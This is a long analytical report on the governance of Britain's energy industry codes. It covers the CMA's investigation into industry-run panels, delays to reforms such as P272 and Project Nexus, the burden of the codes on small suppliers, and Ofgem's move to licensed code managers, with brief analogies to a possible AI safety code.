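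Reviews could have filled the gaps, but Ofgem had opened only a handful since 2010, and each one occupied its staff for a long time. Ofgem mostly dealt with changes one at a time, so it also learned little about how the codes affected one another or how to carry out a major policy through a set of linked changes. This lack of knowledge then became a reason to leave the drafting with the industry.

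The CMA credited Ofgem with significant expertise in judging how a change would affect competition and consumers, and with a good understanding of how the codes were governed. But Ofgem lacked detailed knowledge of provisions that had never come before it. Ofgem also did not want to do the drafting, and told the CMA that it would not be efficient or effective for an economic regulator to have a prominent, ongoing role in writing technical changes.

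About 70% of changes took the ordinary route, in which Ofgem usually became involved only when the panel's recommendation arrived. Ofgem often sent reports back for more work, which the CMA took as a sign that Ofgem was dissatisfied with the analysis. This is evidence that Ofgem did not depend completely on the industry, since it could judge the analysis well enough to see gaps, although it still asked the industry to fill them.

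An AI safety code would probably have the same problem if the regulator saw only the changes that companies submitted. The regulator would learn about the tests that companies wanted to change, but much less about the weak tests that suited them. This is an inference from the energy case, but the mechanism the CMA describes isn't specific to gas or electricity.

### Bias or participation?

Several of the six largest firms told the CMA that the problem was low participation by small companies, not bias. They said small companies had limited resources and had to be selective about where they took part. Centrica, which owned British Gas, pointed out that the gas retail code had a seat reserved for a small supplier, but that none had volunteered for it until the end of 2014. First Utility, the supplier that took the seat, confirmed that limited resources restricted participation and said it lacked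 the resources to be active on all the other codes as well.

The empty seat is good evidence that the membership rules did not keep small firms out, but it is less reassuring about the results. If only large firms can spare people for the meetings, their experience and cost estimates will shape the drafts, whatever the attendees intend. The CMA came close to saying this. It accepted that the panels were balanced but thought that seats alone would not solve the problem, because taking part cost small firms too much. A rule can come to favour large firms because small firms don't take part or because the panel is biased. These causes call for different remedies, but a small supplier may find the resulting rule just as hard to live with either way.

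A critic of the reform, whom Utility Week identifies as Edwards, argued that industry capture of regulation, though a real issue, was not inherent to panels, and that Ofgem could prevent it by playing a larger part in choosing their members. That would address the suspicion that firms elect people to look after their interests, but it would do little about the shortage of experts outside the industry, because Ofgem would be choosing from the same small group.

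RWE, whose British supply business was one of the six, complained instead that Ofgem decided changes for reasons other than economic efficiency. By its account, Ofgem had rejected the transmission losses proposal despite finding that it served the code objectives better, and had approved P272 despite holding evidence that it would lower efficiency. Ofgem's own assessment found the quantifiable effects of P272 "broadly cost-neutral" for consumers, though it considered its estimate of their savings conservative. RWE had grounds for calling that a weak case on efficiency. But its complaint is evidence that the largest firms had not captured Ofgem, because a regulator under their control would not have overruled the panel on a change whose costs fell heavily on some of them.

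The Exeter researchers objected that the code objectives themselves were too narrow. IGov gives the example of wind farms in the 2000s. Under the Connection and Use of System Code, a new power station could not connect until the network company had finished any necessary reinforcement of the wider grid, and many wind farms faced long delays. Several attempts to change the rule failed, many because they did not fit the code's objectives, and in 2010 the government imposed a new approach. Power stations that were already connected did not have to wait, so the old rule gave them an advantage over newcomers even if none of their owners had tried to influence a panel.

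### The form of capture the evidence supports

The 2015 data do not support the claim that the six largest firms controlled the panels. The firms had too few votes, their interests often differed, and the CMA found no sign of deliberate obstruction. Established companies did hold most of the panel seats for most codes, if suppliers and network companies are counted as one group. That majority helps explain why panels were reluctant to make disruptive changes, but it is less useful for explaining any particular vote.

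The evidence for informational capture is stronger. The firms held most of the expertise and supplied the cost figures, and Ofgem usually got involved late. In P272, doubts about the firms' numbers contributed to the panel's recommendation against change, but Ofgem did its own analysis and overruled the panel. Proving informational capture would require a decision that Ofgem got wrong because the industry's analysis misled it, and neither the CMA nor Lockwood and colleagues establish one. The Exeter researchers themselves write of a high risk of capture. The evidence shows that Ofgem depended on the firms it regulated, but not how often that dependence changed the outcome.

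Changing who casts the votes would not remove that dependence. The UK government and Ofgem (2026) are replacing the industry-run process with independent code managers, but suppliers will still know more than anyone else about their own systems and costs. In its response to Ofgem on the reform, the consumer body Citizens Advice described the gaps in resources and information between firms as structural. It asked for appeal rights that would let a wide range of stakeholders challenge both the code managers and Ofgem.

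## Why did some changes take years?

P272, the modification in which suppliers' own cost estimates became a reason for rejection, took almost six years from proposal to final deadline. Most code changes moved much faster. The CMA's figures for eight codes show that, when the panel had been unanimous, Ofgem took an average of 34 days or less to decide under seven of them and 76 days under the Balancing and Settlement Code. In *Codes Governance* (2015), a submission to the CMA, Ofgem accepted that the industry-led process worked well for small, uncontested changes, but complained that it could not deliver large reforms or reforms that affected several codes at once.

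To find out why, the CMA asked the consultancy Cornwall Energy to prepare case studies of six changes, and published its own conclusions in an annex to *Codes and regulatory governance*. Ofgem had led two of the six. The other four concerned electricity settlement, gas settlement, energy lost on the transmission network, and the time it takes to switch supplier.

### P272: half-hourly settlement for larger businesses

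Settlement works out what each supplier owes for the electricity its customers used in every half hour. A traditional meter records only a running total, so the system estimates the use in each half hour by spreading that total across the day in a standard pattern. In April 2009 the energy ministry, then called DECC, told suppliers to fit their larger business customers with advanced meters by April 2014. These meters could record usage every half hour and send the readings remotely. But the ministry did not require anyone to use the readings in settlement, so a supplier could install the new meters and keep paying based on estimates.

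SmartestEnergy, a small supplier to large businesses, proposed P272 in May 2011 to close this gap by April 2014. The workgroup supported the idea but in January 2012 recommended rejecting the proposal because of the charges for using local electricity networks, which fall under a different code. The network companies billed half-hourly customers site by site and typically charged them more. If thousands of businesses had become half-hourly customers under those rules, the companies would have had to bill each one individually, and suppliers would have had a reason to avoid the change.

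Ofgem asked for more modelling. The revised analysis of November 2012 gave estimates ranging from a loss of more than £100 million to a return of over four times the cost. The panel cited these wide ranges against the change and recommended rejection in December 2012. Ofgem did its own assessment and said in October 2013 that it was inclined to approve a version with a later start date. In February 2014 it accepted that the network charges were not ready and asked the panel to consult on a start in spring 2016. It approved the change on 29 October 2014, to take effect on 1 April 2016.

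In March 2015 the panel asked for another twelve months, and Ofgem refused. RWE then raised an urgent proposal, P322, with new arrangements for moving customers across. The final deadline became 1 April 2017, which gave the industry the extra year that Ofgem had refused.

The panel made its recommendation about 19 months after the proposal. Ofgem took another 22 months to approve the change, and the deadline came 29 months after that. The panel stage was therefore the shortest of the three, although part of the final stage was due to suppliers asking for more time.

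### Project Nexus

Gas settlement had a similar weakness on a larger scale. Its rules had changed little since the retail market opened to competition in the late 1990s, and they relied on estimates of annual use for most customers. Project Nexus was meant to replace both the rules and the central computer system, UK Link, so that settlement could use actual meter readings.

A workgroup began meeting in 2009, and the industry spent four years discussing what the new system should do. Between August 2011 and September 2012 firms raised six modifications to the gas network code, one of which they later merged into the others. The last approval came in March 2015, with a launch date of 1 October. Xoserve, the company that ran UK Link for the gas networks, had already warned that delivering Nexus alongside changes required by European rules carried an "exceptionally high level of risks". In February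 2015 Ofgem decided to hire an independent project manager and set up a steering group. In May the consultancy PwC told that group that an October launch was unlikely because firms would not have enough time to test their own systems before the joint trials.

The new system also missed a later target of October 2016. It went live on 1 June 2017, twenty months after the date agreed in the code and about eight years after the workgroup first met.

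The panel supported Nexus, so its vote does not explain the delay. Ofgem had been able to lead complex changes since 2010 but left this one to the industry. In July 2012 it noted that firms were committed to the reform, but it was worried about their pace. The CMA accepted that uncertainty about the national smart meter programme explained some of the early delay, but found the delays after 2012 difficult to justify. The delays mainly hurt small suppliers that served one type of customer, because the old system kept them from getting the full benefit of new products.

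### Transmission losses

About 2% of total spending on electricity pays for energy lost as it travels along high-voltage lines. The Balancing and Settlement Code shared out these losses in proportion to metered energy, regardless of location, so a generator far from demand paid at the same rate as one close to it. Charging by location would have given companies a reason to build and run power stations where less energy would be lost. It would also have moved money between generators and suppliers in the north and south of Britain.

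Firms raised three proposals for such a charge between April and October 2002, and GEMA approved one in January 2003. A judicial review claim that the decision was procedurally flawed then delayed the outcome. By the time Ofgem was ready to act, the panel's deadlines had passed and Ofgem no longer had the power to bring in the change.

About two years later firms tried again with four more proposals. The panel recommended rejecting all of them. Ofgem was inclined to approve but wanted to analyse the benefits further, and missed the panel's deadline while it consulted. An affected company challenged Ofgem, and the High Court held that Ofgem could not approve a change to this code after the panel's deadline. In July 2008 Ofgem announced it would not appeal.

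The panel's vote was only advisory, but under the ruling its timetable could end a proposal that the regulator favoured. The CMA called the timetables rigid and unrealistic, but did not suggest that the panel had set them to defeat the change. Ofgem's 2010 reforms fixed the problem by letting the regulator send reports back, and the panel lost its power to set binding deadlines. The CMA thought locational charging would probably have been introduced at the first attempt without those deadlines.

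RWE made the third attempt, P229, in November 2008. The panel again recommended rejection, and this time Ofgem rejected it too, in September 2011. Ofgem concluded that P229 would promote efficiency and competition, as the code objectives required. But the benefits looked modest and uncertain beside the large sums that would change hands, and Ofgem was not convinced that consumers would gain. The regulator's own judgement ended this attempt, so blaming only the industry doesn't explain the whole case.

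The CMA disagreed with that judgement. Its *Decision on AECs and remedies* (2016), part of the final report on its energy inquiry, concluded that the lack of locational charging distorted competition between generators. The CMA ordered National Grid to reflect location in imbalance charges from 1 April 2018 and to propose a modification in line with P229. The law lets the CMA impose binding orders after a market investigation, so the principle of locational charging no longer depended on persuading a panel or Ofgem.

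Charging by location therefore took 16 years from the first proposal. The order is still in force. The CMA's *Review of the Energy Market Investigation (Electricity Transmission Losses) Order 2016* (2024) transferred the duty to the new National Energy System Operator, after the energy ministry warned that the reorganisation could leave the order without effect. The CMA received one response to its consultation, which supported the change.

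### Faster switching

In November 2011 the government, acting on European legislation, required suppliers to promise in their contracts that customers could switch within 21 days. But between early 2012 and early 2013, more than 20% of electricity switches and more than 80% of gas switches at the large suppliers still took longer than three weeks. In December 2013 Ofgem proposed making the time limit a direct duty in suppliers' licences, and the duty took effect on 1 September 2014.

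The code changes went ahead alongside it. Firms proposed the electricity modifications in November 2013 and the gas ones in January 2014. The panels and Ofgem approved them, and all were in force by 7 November 2014. Switching times fell from five weeks to 17 days.

The CMA thought that Ofgem's licence change and the threat of further government regulation had probably driven the quick response. It also described the modification as relatively easy, with little or no financial impact on suppliers. Either the strong threat or the low stakes could explain the speed, and we can't tell from this case which did, because both were present.

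Later events suggest that the low stakes mattered a great deal. Ofgem planned to introduce next-day switching by 2019, which meant connecting suppliers to a new central service. That service opened in July 2022, with a switching standard of five working days.

### Do large, uneven costs explain the delay?

The CMA's starting hypothesis was that a change would struggle to get through on time if it had large financial consequences for the firms discussing it, especially unequal ones. A firm that expects to lose heavily has good reason to question every estimate, while firms that expect small gains have little reason to spend staff time arguing back. The table shows the four cases, with elapsed times measured from the first formal proposal, or from the first workgroup meetings for Nexus.

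| Change | Start | In force | Elapsed | Money at stake for firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P272 | May 2011 | April 2017 | Nearly 6 years | Costs of £46 million to £199 million, higher for suppliers with old systems |
| Project Nexus | 2009 | June 2017 | About 8 years | Large differences between firms, with no total in the CMA's study |
| Transmission losses | April 2002 | April 2018 | 16 years | Large transfers between regions, modest overall gain |
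| 17-day switching | November 2013 | November 2014 | 1 year | Little or none |

The CMA predicted this pattern and concluded that all six of its case studies supported the hypothesis. But it had picked the cases with its hypotheses in mind, and only one involved little money. It did not look for costly changes that had gone through quickly, which would have been the best test.

P507, the urgent change to suppliers' scaling factors, moved millions of pounds a month between suppliers, by Drax's estimate, yet took effect in under five months. But it was much simpler than P272, since it restored factors that the industry had used until a few months earlier. Large and uneven costs probably cause the most delay when a change also requires every firm to build something new, because the firms that expect to lose can then raise objections that are both self-interested and technically correct.

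Uneven costs also lead some firms to support a change. SmartestEnergy proposed P272, and RWE, one of the six largest firms, proposed P229. Uneven costs are a good explanation for why there was a fight, but a weaker one for why it lasted so long. That also depended on whether anyone had the authority to end it, and in the losses case the High Court found that Ofgem did not have that authority after the deadline.

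If an AI safety code followed the same pattern, the rules that took longest to adopt would be those that cost one developer much more than its competitors, such as a test that was expensive for only one company because of how it built its models. This is an inference from a few energy cases, but firms in both industries have the same reason to resist unequal costs.

### Government, technology and the other codes

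The CMA also asked whether DECC and Ofgem had hindered each other. In the case of P272, they largely had. When DECC changed the licences in 2009, it could have required suppliers to use the half-hourly readings as well as install the meters, and P272 might not have been needed. DECC's first attempt at faster switching also did not work until Ofgem rewrote the duty. The CMA treated this as partial support for its second hypothesis, because it was not clear that the problem was systematic or avoidable. Poor coordination explains little of the delay to Nexus, where the industry already agreed on the aim but was slow to carry it out.

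Technical obstacles were real in at least two cases. Ofgem eventually agreed with the P272 workgroup about network charges and moved the start date because of them, which is strong evidence that the objection was more than a delaying tactic. However, SmartestEnergy had pointed out the same problem in its original proposal and asked for work on the charges to run in parallel. The fix took almost three and a half years, until October 2014, partly because the charges belonged to a different code with its own process.

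Coordination between the codes was weak. If a change might affect another code, the administrator only had to contact that code's administrator, and nothing defined what this meant. A joint forum for the electricity codes had stopped meeting in October 2013. Lockwood and colleagues add that no single body was responsible for major changes that cut across codes. Still, the 17-day switching changes went through in a year, even though they affected two gas codes and the electricity retail agreement. Several codes can change together when nobody has much to lose, but each additional code gives anyone who would lose out another place to object.

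Lockwood and colleagues also blame the narrow code objectives. They argue that because these left out social and environmental goals, a panel could not in practice recommend a change on sustainability grounds, and that Ofgem took its own wider duties into account too late to make up for it. This explains the wind farm connections of the 2000s better than the four cases here. The transmission losses case was the reverse, since Ofgem thought P229 met the code objectives but failed on the wider ones.

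### Ofgem's reviews were slow too

If industry control were the main cause of delay, reviews led by Ofgem should have been much faster. Ofgem made that argument when it created Significant Code Reviews in its *Code Governance Review* (2010), and supported it with an estimate of the cost of delay.

One example is electricity cash-out, the prices that firms pay or receive when the power they bought or generated does not match what they sold or their customers used. From 2003, firms proposed nine separate modifications to these prices, several of them incompatible with one another. One problem was that the prices included the cost of managing bottlenecks on the network, which was unrelated to a firm's imbalance. Ofgem had estimated that this inflated cash-out charges by £37 million a year, or about £100 million since the market rules changed in 2005. A modification called P217 largely removed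 the distortion in November 2009. Ofgem assumed that a single review could have made the same fix in 2005 and avoided that £100 million.

Several respondents doubted this. Some said the industry had come to understand the problem only by arguing over successive proposals, so one early review would not have arrived at P217. Others said the £37 million was mostly a transfer between firms that were good at balancing and firms that were not. Ofgem conceded that there was a transfer and that consumers would not receive the full saving in the short term. It answered that the distorted prices encouraged firms to spend too much on avoiding imbalances, and that customers might eventually pay for this.

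The £100 million is therefore better read as the size of the distorted charges than as a loss to households, which must have been smaller, though Ofgem did not calculate by how much. The estimate's timing is also optimistic. Ofgem allowed 18 months for a review and six for the resulting modifications, so if a review had started in August 2003, when the first proposals appeared, the modifications would have been finished in August 2005.

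The real reviews took much longer. Lockwood and colleagues, citing Ofgem, report that the first three took between 32 and 44 months. At that speed, a review begun in August 2003 would have ended between April 2006 and April 2007. The distortion lasted until November 2009, so at £37 million a year the avoidable charges would still have come to roughly £95 million to £135 million, though it remains unclear who actually bore that cost.

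Ofgem's review of gas security took 45 months by the CMA's count, because the reforms were complex and met strong opposition. Ofgem launched the review in January 2011 and expected to publish a decision that October. Companies said that the timetable was too short for such complex issues, and many then opposed the draft policy, which would have let prices rise much higher in a gas emergency. Ofgem held six consultations and more than 20 workshops, and published its final conclusions in September 2014. No workgroup could have held up the text, because Ofgem had a special statutory power to rewrite the gas code for this purpose. Ofgem later admitted that it might have underestimated the analysis and staff that such reforms needed.

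The industry process also slowed the review of electricity imbalance charges. Ofgem began consulting in November 2011, launched the review in August 2012 and expected it to take about 18 months. It published its final policy in May 2014 and directed National Grid to propose the changes. Workgroups then discussed the subject again for almost a year, although Ofgem had already consulted on it at length. The CMA could not see why they needed to ask for the industry's views a second time. Ofgem approved its preferred version in April 2015, against the panel's recommendation. The suppliers Utilita, Ecotricity, Haven and First Utility told the CMA that they had considered appealing but that the financial risk of losing was too great.

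Once the regulator took the lead, the industry no longer controlled when a subject came up, but the same arguments about money took place in the regulator's consultations. Some of them happened twice where the industry still wrote the final text.

### The CMA's finding

In June 2016 the CMA formally concluded its assessment under the Enterprise Act 2002, which asks whether any feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. *Decision on AECs and remedies* concludes that the way the industry governed the codes held back innovation and left the markets lagging behind changes in regulation and government policy. The CMA gave two underlying causes. Code parties had conflicting interests, or limited incentives to promote and deliver policy changes, and Ofgem had too little ability to influence how modifications were developed and implemented.

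The CMA dealt with relations between the ministry and Ofgem in a separate finding on regulatory decision-making, which criticised the lack of any formal way for the two to resolve disagreements in public. This separation fits the evidence, because the case studies linked most of the delay to the firms' interests and Ofgem's weak powers.

Ofgem said it strongly agreed with the provisional version of the codes finding, but its agreement adds little because it had referred the market to the CMA and had already argued, in its 2015 submission, for exploring additional powers for itself. The finding is also about competition, which is what the CMA has the authority to investigate. The CMA did not have to decide whether changes would have been quicker with a public body drafting them, and the gas review suggests they might not have been.

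### Speed since 2016

The reform that followed P272 is the best test of that question. In 2016 the CMA criticised the lack of a firm plan to settle households and most small businesses on half-hourly data. Ofgem opened a Significant Code Review in July 2017, and the Smart Meters Act 2018 gave it the power to change the codes directly for this purpose. Even so, Ofgem did not reach a decision until April 2021. It estimated the net benefit at between £1.6 billion and £4.5 billion by 2045 and expected the industry to finish by October 2025. Instead, suppliers only began moving customers to half-hourly settlement that autumn, under a timetable that ran to May 2027.

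The reform would then have taken almost ten years from the opening of the review. Ofgem controlled the text of the rules for most of that time, so the industry's power over drafting explains little of the delay. Every supplier had to rebuild and test its systems, as with Nexus, and the whole market had to be ready together. A regulator with full power to write the rules might therefore avoid a defeat like Ofgem's in the High Court, but it might not complete a reform like this one much faster.

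The rules for grid connections changed faster. By the end of 2024 developers had applied to connect more than 700 gigawatts of projects, several times what Britain could use. Under the old rules projects mostly queued in the order they had applied, so speculative schemes could hold up projects that were ready to build. In April 2024 National Grid's system operator proposed modifications to reorder the queue, and Ofgem agreed to treat them as urgent. Ofgem received the final reports in December and approved the changes on 15 April 2025, about a year after they were proposed.

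The stakes were huge and very uneven, because a developer could lose a very valuable place in the queue. On the CMA's hypothesis, this change should have been slow. But the proposer was the system operator, which did not own power stations and passed into public ownership in October 2024. The government had also set a 2030 clean power target and published the amounts of each technology it wanted connected, so the ministry, the regulator and the proposer all wanted the same outcome.

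The one-year figure understates how long the process took. The system operator had been consulting on the reform since June 2023, and developers had been complaining about connection delays since the 2000s. Reordering a queue on paper is also quicker than rebuilding every supplier's computer systems, and after the approval the operator still had to sort through the existing projects one by one.

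## Why did the codes become so complex, and whom does that hurt?

P272 waited for years partly because the settlement rules and the charges for using local networks belonged to different codes. In 2015 electricity had seven codes of its own, while gas kept nearly all its rules in one. Boorman and Edwards trace the difference to privatisation in *Code Consolidation Insight Study* (2019), a report Elexon commissioned from the consultancy Cornwall Insight. The gas industry began with a single central body, but the government split electricity into separate functions, which needed rules for dealing with each other. Electricity is also harder to manage, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and there is little storage.

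### How the rulebook grew

The Grid Code and the Distribution Code carried over the engineering standards of the old industry. According to *Appendix 11.2*, the government then developed the commercial codes in two main stages. It produced the Balancing and Settlement Code and the electricity retail agreement to prepare for the new wholesale market of 2001, then the System Operator Transmission Owner Code to prepare for a single market across Britain in 2005. Later, smart meters led to the Smart Energy Code, the first to cover both gas and electricity, and the plan for faster supplier switching led to the Retail Energy Code.

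Each code had its own funding, its own process for changes, and its own requirements for IT systems, reporting and collateral (the security firms post against unpaid bills). Boorman and Edwards thought in 2019 that the structure still served its original purpose, but pointed out that nobody had reviewed it from the ground up since the 2001 market began.

Some of the growth had a good reason. Before 2010, firms had little influence over the methods for calculating network charges. Ofgem then moved those methods into the Connection and Use of System Code and the Uniform Network Code, so that code parties could propose changes to them. This lengthened both codes, which were already long, but it gave small generators a way to challenge the charges they paid.

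### Pages, meetings and money

The usual measure of the codes is "over 10,000 pages". Lockwood and colleagues took that figure from the supplier Good Energy in 2015, and it covered licence documents as well as codes. Ofgem's August 2024 impact assessment gave the same figure for eleven codes alone. Officials may have repeated a round number, so we can't use it to tell whether the rulebook has grown. Counts for single codes are unreliable too. The CMA's March working paper, *Energy market investigation* (2015), put the Connection and Use of System Code at 580 pages. Four months later the CMA put its core sections at more than 1,100.

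The work the codes create matters more to a firm than their length. Ofgem estimated that there were about 150 panel-type meetings a year and that an average modification needed around four working groups, presumably meaning four meetings, according to the CMA. If 100 modifications a year reached Ofgem, as in 2017, the workgroups would add about 400 meetings, bringing the total to more than two every working day. However, Ofgem based its average of four per modification on only 25 modifications. Lockwood and colleagues report that one major supplier kept a spreadsheet of more than 3,000 lines to track its compliance.

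In 2024 Ofgem estimated that firms spend about £68.75 million a year on code governance, and that running the codes under the new code managers would cost £25.2 million. The first figure is little more than an informed guess. Ofgem took the £55 billion that customers spend on energy and assumed that 10% went on general business costs and that 1.25% of those costs related to the codes. It chose 1.25% because that was half the share of its own staff who would work on codes.

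### The case for detail

Energy suppliers compete using the same monopoly wires and pipes. Ofgem argued in *Energy Market Investigation* (2014), its first submission to the CMA, that this competition depends on detailed and extensive rules. Boorman and Edwards estimate that the codes contain, or are linked to or influence, 80% to 90% of a household's energy bill. "Influence" is a loose test, but a lot of money does depend on the codes' formulas. For example, suppliers' shares of the cost of several renewable energy schemes depend on volumes calculated under the Balancing and Settlement Code. If the rule for calculating those volumes were vague, two suppliers could disagree about who owed what, and each would prefer the answer that cost it less.

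Several companies told the CMA that the codes were complex because the industry was, and the CMA agreed to some extent. But Lockwood and colleagues describe the codes in Denmark and other Scandinavian countries as simpler, more reliant on general principles and less often changed. An electricity market can therefore work with less text, although Lockwood and colleagues don't compare how well the systems perform.

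Exact rules on who owes what are hard to avoid, but there is much less justification for giving every code a different procedure. *Appendix 11.2* accepts that procedural differences not required by the nature of the code could burden small firms unnecessarily.

### Why small firms pay more

A supplier needs much the same expertise to understand a rule change whether it has 50,000 customers or five million. If following the codes cost each firm £500,000 a year, the larger firm would pay 10p per customer and the smaller £10. In practice the larger firm would have some extra work, but nothing like a hundred times as much. Taking part in changes to the codes costs extra, and a firm short of staff can save that money by not taking part.

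Small suppliers told the Competition and Markets Authority that they struggled to take part in changing the codes. Ecotricity said it lacked the resources to propose a modification and had never done so. Co-op Energy said the effort was completely disproportionate for newcomers. First Utility said it had only recently begun to influence some changes and could not match the older firms. All three companies had an interest in complaining, but the small supplier's seat on the gas retail panel stood empty until First Utility took it in late 2014, which supports their account.

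More recent evidence is mixed. The Smart Energy Code Company's *CCG Members 2025*, a membership list for one of that code's committees, shows three large suppliers, one small supplier and a vacant seat for a second small supplier. But a network operator's seat and a consumer seat were also vacant, so the cost to small firms can't fully explain the vacancies.

Smaller firms had ways to share the burden. According to Centrica, Energy UK represented smaller generators on the Grid Code, much as Cornwall Energy did for smaller suppliers. Sharing a representative costs less than attending alone, but the representative can't easily argue a point on which its clients disagree. Licence Lite, the scheme for partnering with a larger supplier, had received some partial applications by 2015, but no supplier was using it yet.

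Collateral was a smaller problem than it first appeared. Some small suppliers said they posted more than they needed because they could not predict each code's requirement and feared the consequences of falling short. Pooling the requirements would save money if one fell when another rose, but the CMA found that they generally rose together, with energy prices and demand, and expected little saving.

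Complexity did not keep newcomers out altogether. Boorman and Edwards describe significant new entry into generation and supply by 2019, including by technology companies and local authorities. The evidence better supports a narrower harm: small firms entered the market but had little part in changing its rules. An AI safety code could have the same effect if keeping up with it took several full-time specialists. A company with thousands of employees could spare them for drafting meetings, while a small developer would probably just have to obey the resulting rules.

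### One policy, several modifications

The codes overlap because they regulate the same activity for different purposes. In P272, for example, the same meter readings affected both settlement and network charges.

*Appendix 11.2* describes two ways this creates extra work. A new law or technology may affect several parts of the market at once, so several codes have to change. Or a change to one code may leave another out of date, for instance by altering a term that both define. Ofgem calls the follow-up change a consequential modification. Its only benefit is keeping the codes consistent, but it still goes through a process.

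The clearest example is in gas, where independent pipeline companies have their own version of the Uniform Network Code, parts of which simply refer to the main one. Ofgem counted 28 modifications to the independent companies' code since April 2020, and only six were unrelated to changes in the main code or to outside requirements that affected both. The industry often had to repeat discussions it had already held about the main code.

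Related modifications also moved at different speeds. When a Significant Code Review led to proposals under several codes, Ofgem could hold back its decisions until the last proposal arrived. But in 2015 it had no power to ensure that the approved changes took effect together. Most codes required their panels to set up "working arrangements" with other panels without defining the phrase, and the Distribution Code required no coordination.

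Overlap between codes is a poor explanation for the longest delays. Project Nexus launched in 2008 and went live about nine years later, even though gas had one dominant code. Putting the rules in one document removes some repeated work, but it does not make firms agree or finish their computer systems sooner.

### "Critical friends" without enforcement

Ofgem's first remedy for small firms was the Code Administration Code of Practice of 2010. Under its first principle, administrators should act as a "critical friend" to everyone with an interest in a change, and pay particular attention to small firms and consumer representatives. This includes helping them draft proposals and making sure their views are debated in meetings. Another principle is that documents should be in clear English. Administrators report their performance each year, partly through a survey of users.

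The CMA thought this had helped. Most administrators had published guides for newcomers, and Elexon offered free training and assigned a support manager to every company. But the Energy Networks Association, which ran the Distribution Code, still had no guide in July 2015. Ofgem could do little about that because National Grid was the only administrator that held a licence, and so the only one with a legal duty to follow the principles.

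Administrators were not always independent either. *Appendix 11.2* notes that the Joint Office of Gas Transporters, which administered the main gas code, consisted entirely of staff on loan from the gas network companies. A small firm that wanted to challenge a network charge had to seek help from people employed by the companies that collected it. The CMA did not report that the Joint Office had treated anyone unfairly.

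Lockwood and colleagues conclude that administrators applied the code of practice unevenly and that oversight was weak. Their sources included EDF, one of the six largest energy firms, so the criticism did not come only from small companies. A diligent administrator could explain a proposal to a small supplier but still could not attend four workgroup meetings on its behalf.

### Merging the codes

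Elexon told the CMA that there were too many codes and that merging them would remove barriers to competition. Elexon administered one of the largest codes, so it might have gained work from a merger. The CMA doubted that merging the electricity codes would help competition by itself and was more interested in common procedures and better coordination.

Ofgem has gone further by merging codes. The Retail Energy Code absorbed the older retail codes between January 2020 and September 2021. In August 2024, Ofgem announced three more mergers, which will turn eight codes into three (*Implementation of energy code reform consultation decision*, 2024). The Balancing and Settlement Code, the Retail Energy Code and the Smart Energy Code will stay separate. The table gives Ofgem's estimates of each merger's net benefit from 2024 to 2036.

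| New code | Codes it combines | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity commercial code | Connection and Use of System Code; Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement | £3m | £14m | £25m |
| Electricity technical code | Grid Code; Distribution Code; System Operator Transmission Owner Code; Security and Quality of Supply Standard | −£3m | £10m | £22m |
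| Gas network code | Uniform Network Code; the independent companies' version | £2m | £15m | £27m |

Ofgem also considered merging the electricity codes by network, with one code for transmission and one for distribution. It preferred to merge them by subject because more generators and batteries now connect to local networks. Power therefore flows in both directions, and decisions on one network increasingly affect the other. Merging by subject also had a higher central estimate, £24 million against £19 million.

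Even the central estimates are modest. They total £39 million over twelve years, or about £3 million a year, compared with the roughly £96 million a year that Ofgem estimated was spent on code governance. They also depend on assumptions, because Ofgem lacked data on the savings from merging codes and assumed they would be between 10% and 30%. It weighed these savings against the one-off costs of about 16 months of drafting, meetings and consultation.

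The first version of the assessment put the total benefit at between £22 million and £187 million. After respondents objected that this was too high, Ofgem halved its assumption about how much firms spend on the codes, and the range fell to between £2 million and £75 million. It decided not to collect spending figures from the firms, because their costs varied so widely that precise modelling would have needed a disproportionate amount of information. Ofgem's tests suggest that a slow merger would reduce the benefit further, though two of the three mergers would still bring a net benefit on its most pessimistic timetable.

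Energy UK (2024) broadly supported the mergers but called some of the stated benefits potentially misleading. Ofgem had cited closer alignment between transmission and distribution charges as a benefit, but Energy UK thought this depended on policy decisions, not on how the codes were arranged. In its final assessment, Ofgem accepted that merging codes would not align the charges by itself.

The assessment does not estimate how much small firms would save, because it treats all code parties as one group. Small firms may notice little difference at first. Ofgem plans to merge the contracts and governance rules but leave the operational rules unchanged, so a merged code will initially contain two or more sets of operational rules. Code managers will be responsible for simplifying the text. Some respondents feared that small gas firms would lose their say in a larger code, and Ofgem is relying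 on new advisory forums to prevent this.

A common procedure could help small firms before the codes are merged. Ofgem's March decision, *Implementation of energy code reform* (2026), included draft text for a single modification process for every code. A firm that learned the process for one code would then know it for the rest, even if the mergers ran late. According to HSF Kramer, the workgroups for the mergers were not due to start until summer 2026. Ofgem dropped its plan to cap membership of those workgroups, which avoids turning small firms away, but companies with staff to spare will find it easiest to attend.

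## What is replacing the industry panels?

Companies called code managers will take over the work of the panels and the code administrators. Ofgem will license them, set their priorities each year and have the power to revoke their licences. Firms that have to obey a code will still give advice and vote in a new forum, but the code manager will make the recommendation that goes to Ofgem. No code manager had started work by 5 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet that the new system is faster, cheaper or fairer than the old one.

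### Ten years from recommendation to licence

Ofgem first tried to improve the panels. Its 2010 and 2013 reforms brought in Significant Code Reviews, the self-governance route and the power to send reports back. Its 2016 reforms let it raise a modification itself after a review. Ofgem gained influence each time, but the panels still handled most changes.

In June 2016 the CMA also recommended that the government make running a code a licensed activity and let Ofgem change codes directly in exceptional circumstances, and that Ofgem publish a strategic direction for the codes. The CMA could order National Grid to act on transmission losses, but only Parliament could create a new kind of licence, so the licensing proposal was up to ministers.

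The ministry and Ofgem consulted on a replacement in 2019 and again in 2021. The 2021 consultation offered two designs. In one, Ofgem would set the direction and separate code managers would run the codes. In the other, a planned new system operator would do both jobs. The government chose the first in April 2022, and Parliament passed the Energy Act in October 2023. A UK government memorandum on later legislation under the Act traces the new arrangements to the CMA's concerns. The first code manager will start work more than ten years after the CMA's recommendation, a longer period than Project Nexus took.

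The Act makes managing a code a licensed activity, and Ofgem chooses who does it. A code enters the new system when the energy secretary designates it. To prepare the codes for this, Ofgem has temporary powers to rewrite codes and licences, change or end contracts, and demand information. These powers last seven years from the date the Act became law, according to an Ofgem briefing (2024), so they expire in October 2030.

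### Who runs which code in December 2026

Ofgem is moving the codes across in three phases. The first covers the Retail Energy Code and the Balancing and Settlement Code, and the second covers two of the three merged codes. The third covers the merged electricity technical code and the Smart Energy Code.

| Phase | Code | Proposed code manager | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail Energy Code | Retail Energy Code Company (RECCo) | Ofgem has decided to grant the licence, which starts when the energy secretary designates the code |
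| 1 | Balancing and Settlement Code | Elexon | Ofgem proposed a licence in August 2025 but has announced no final decision, and the panel is still in charge |
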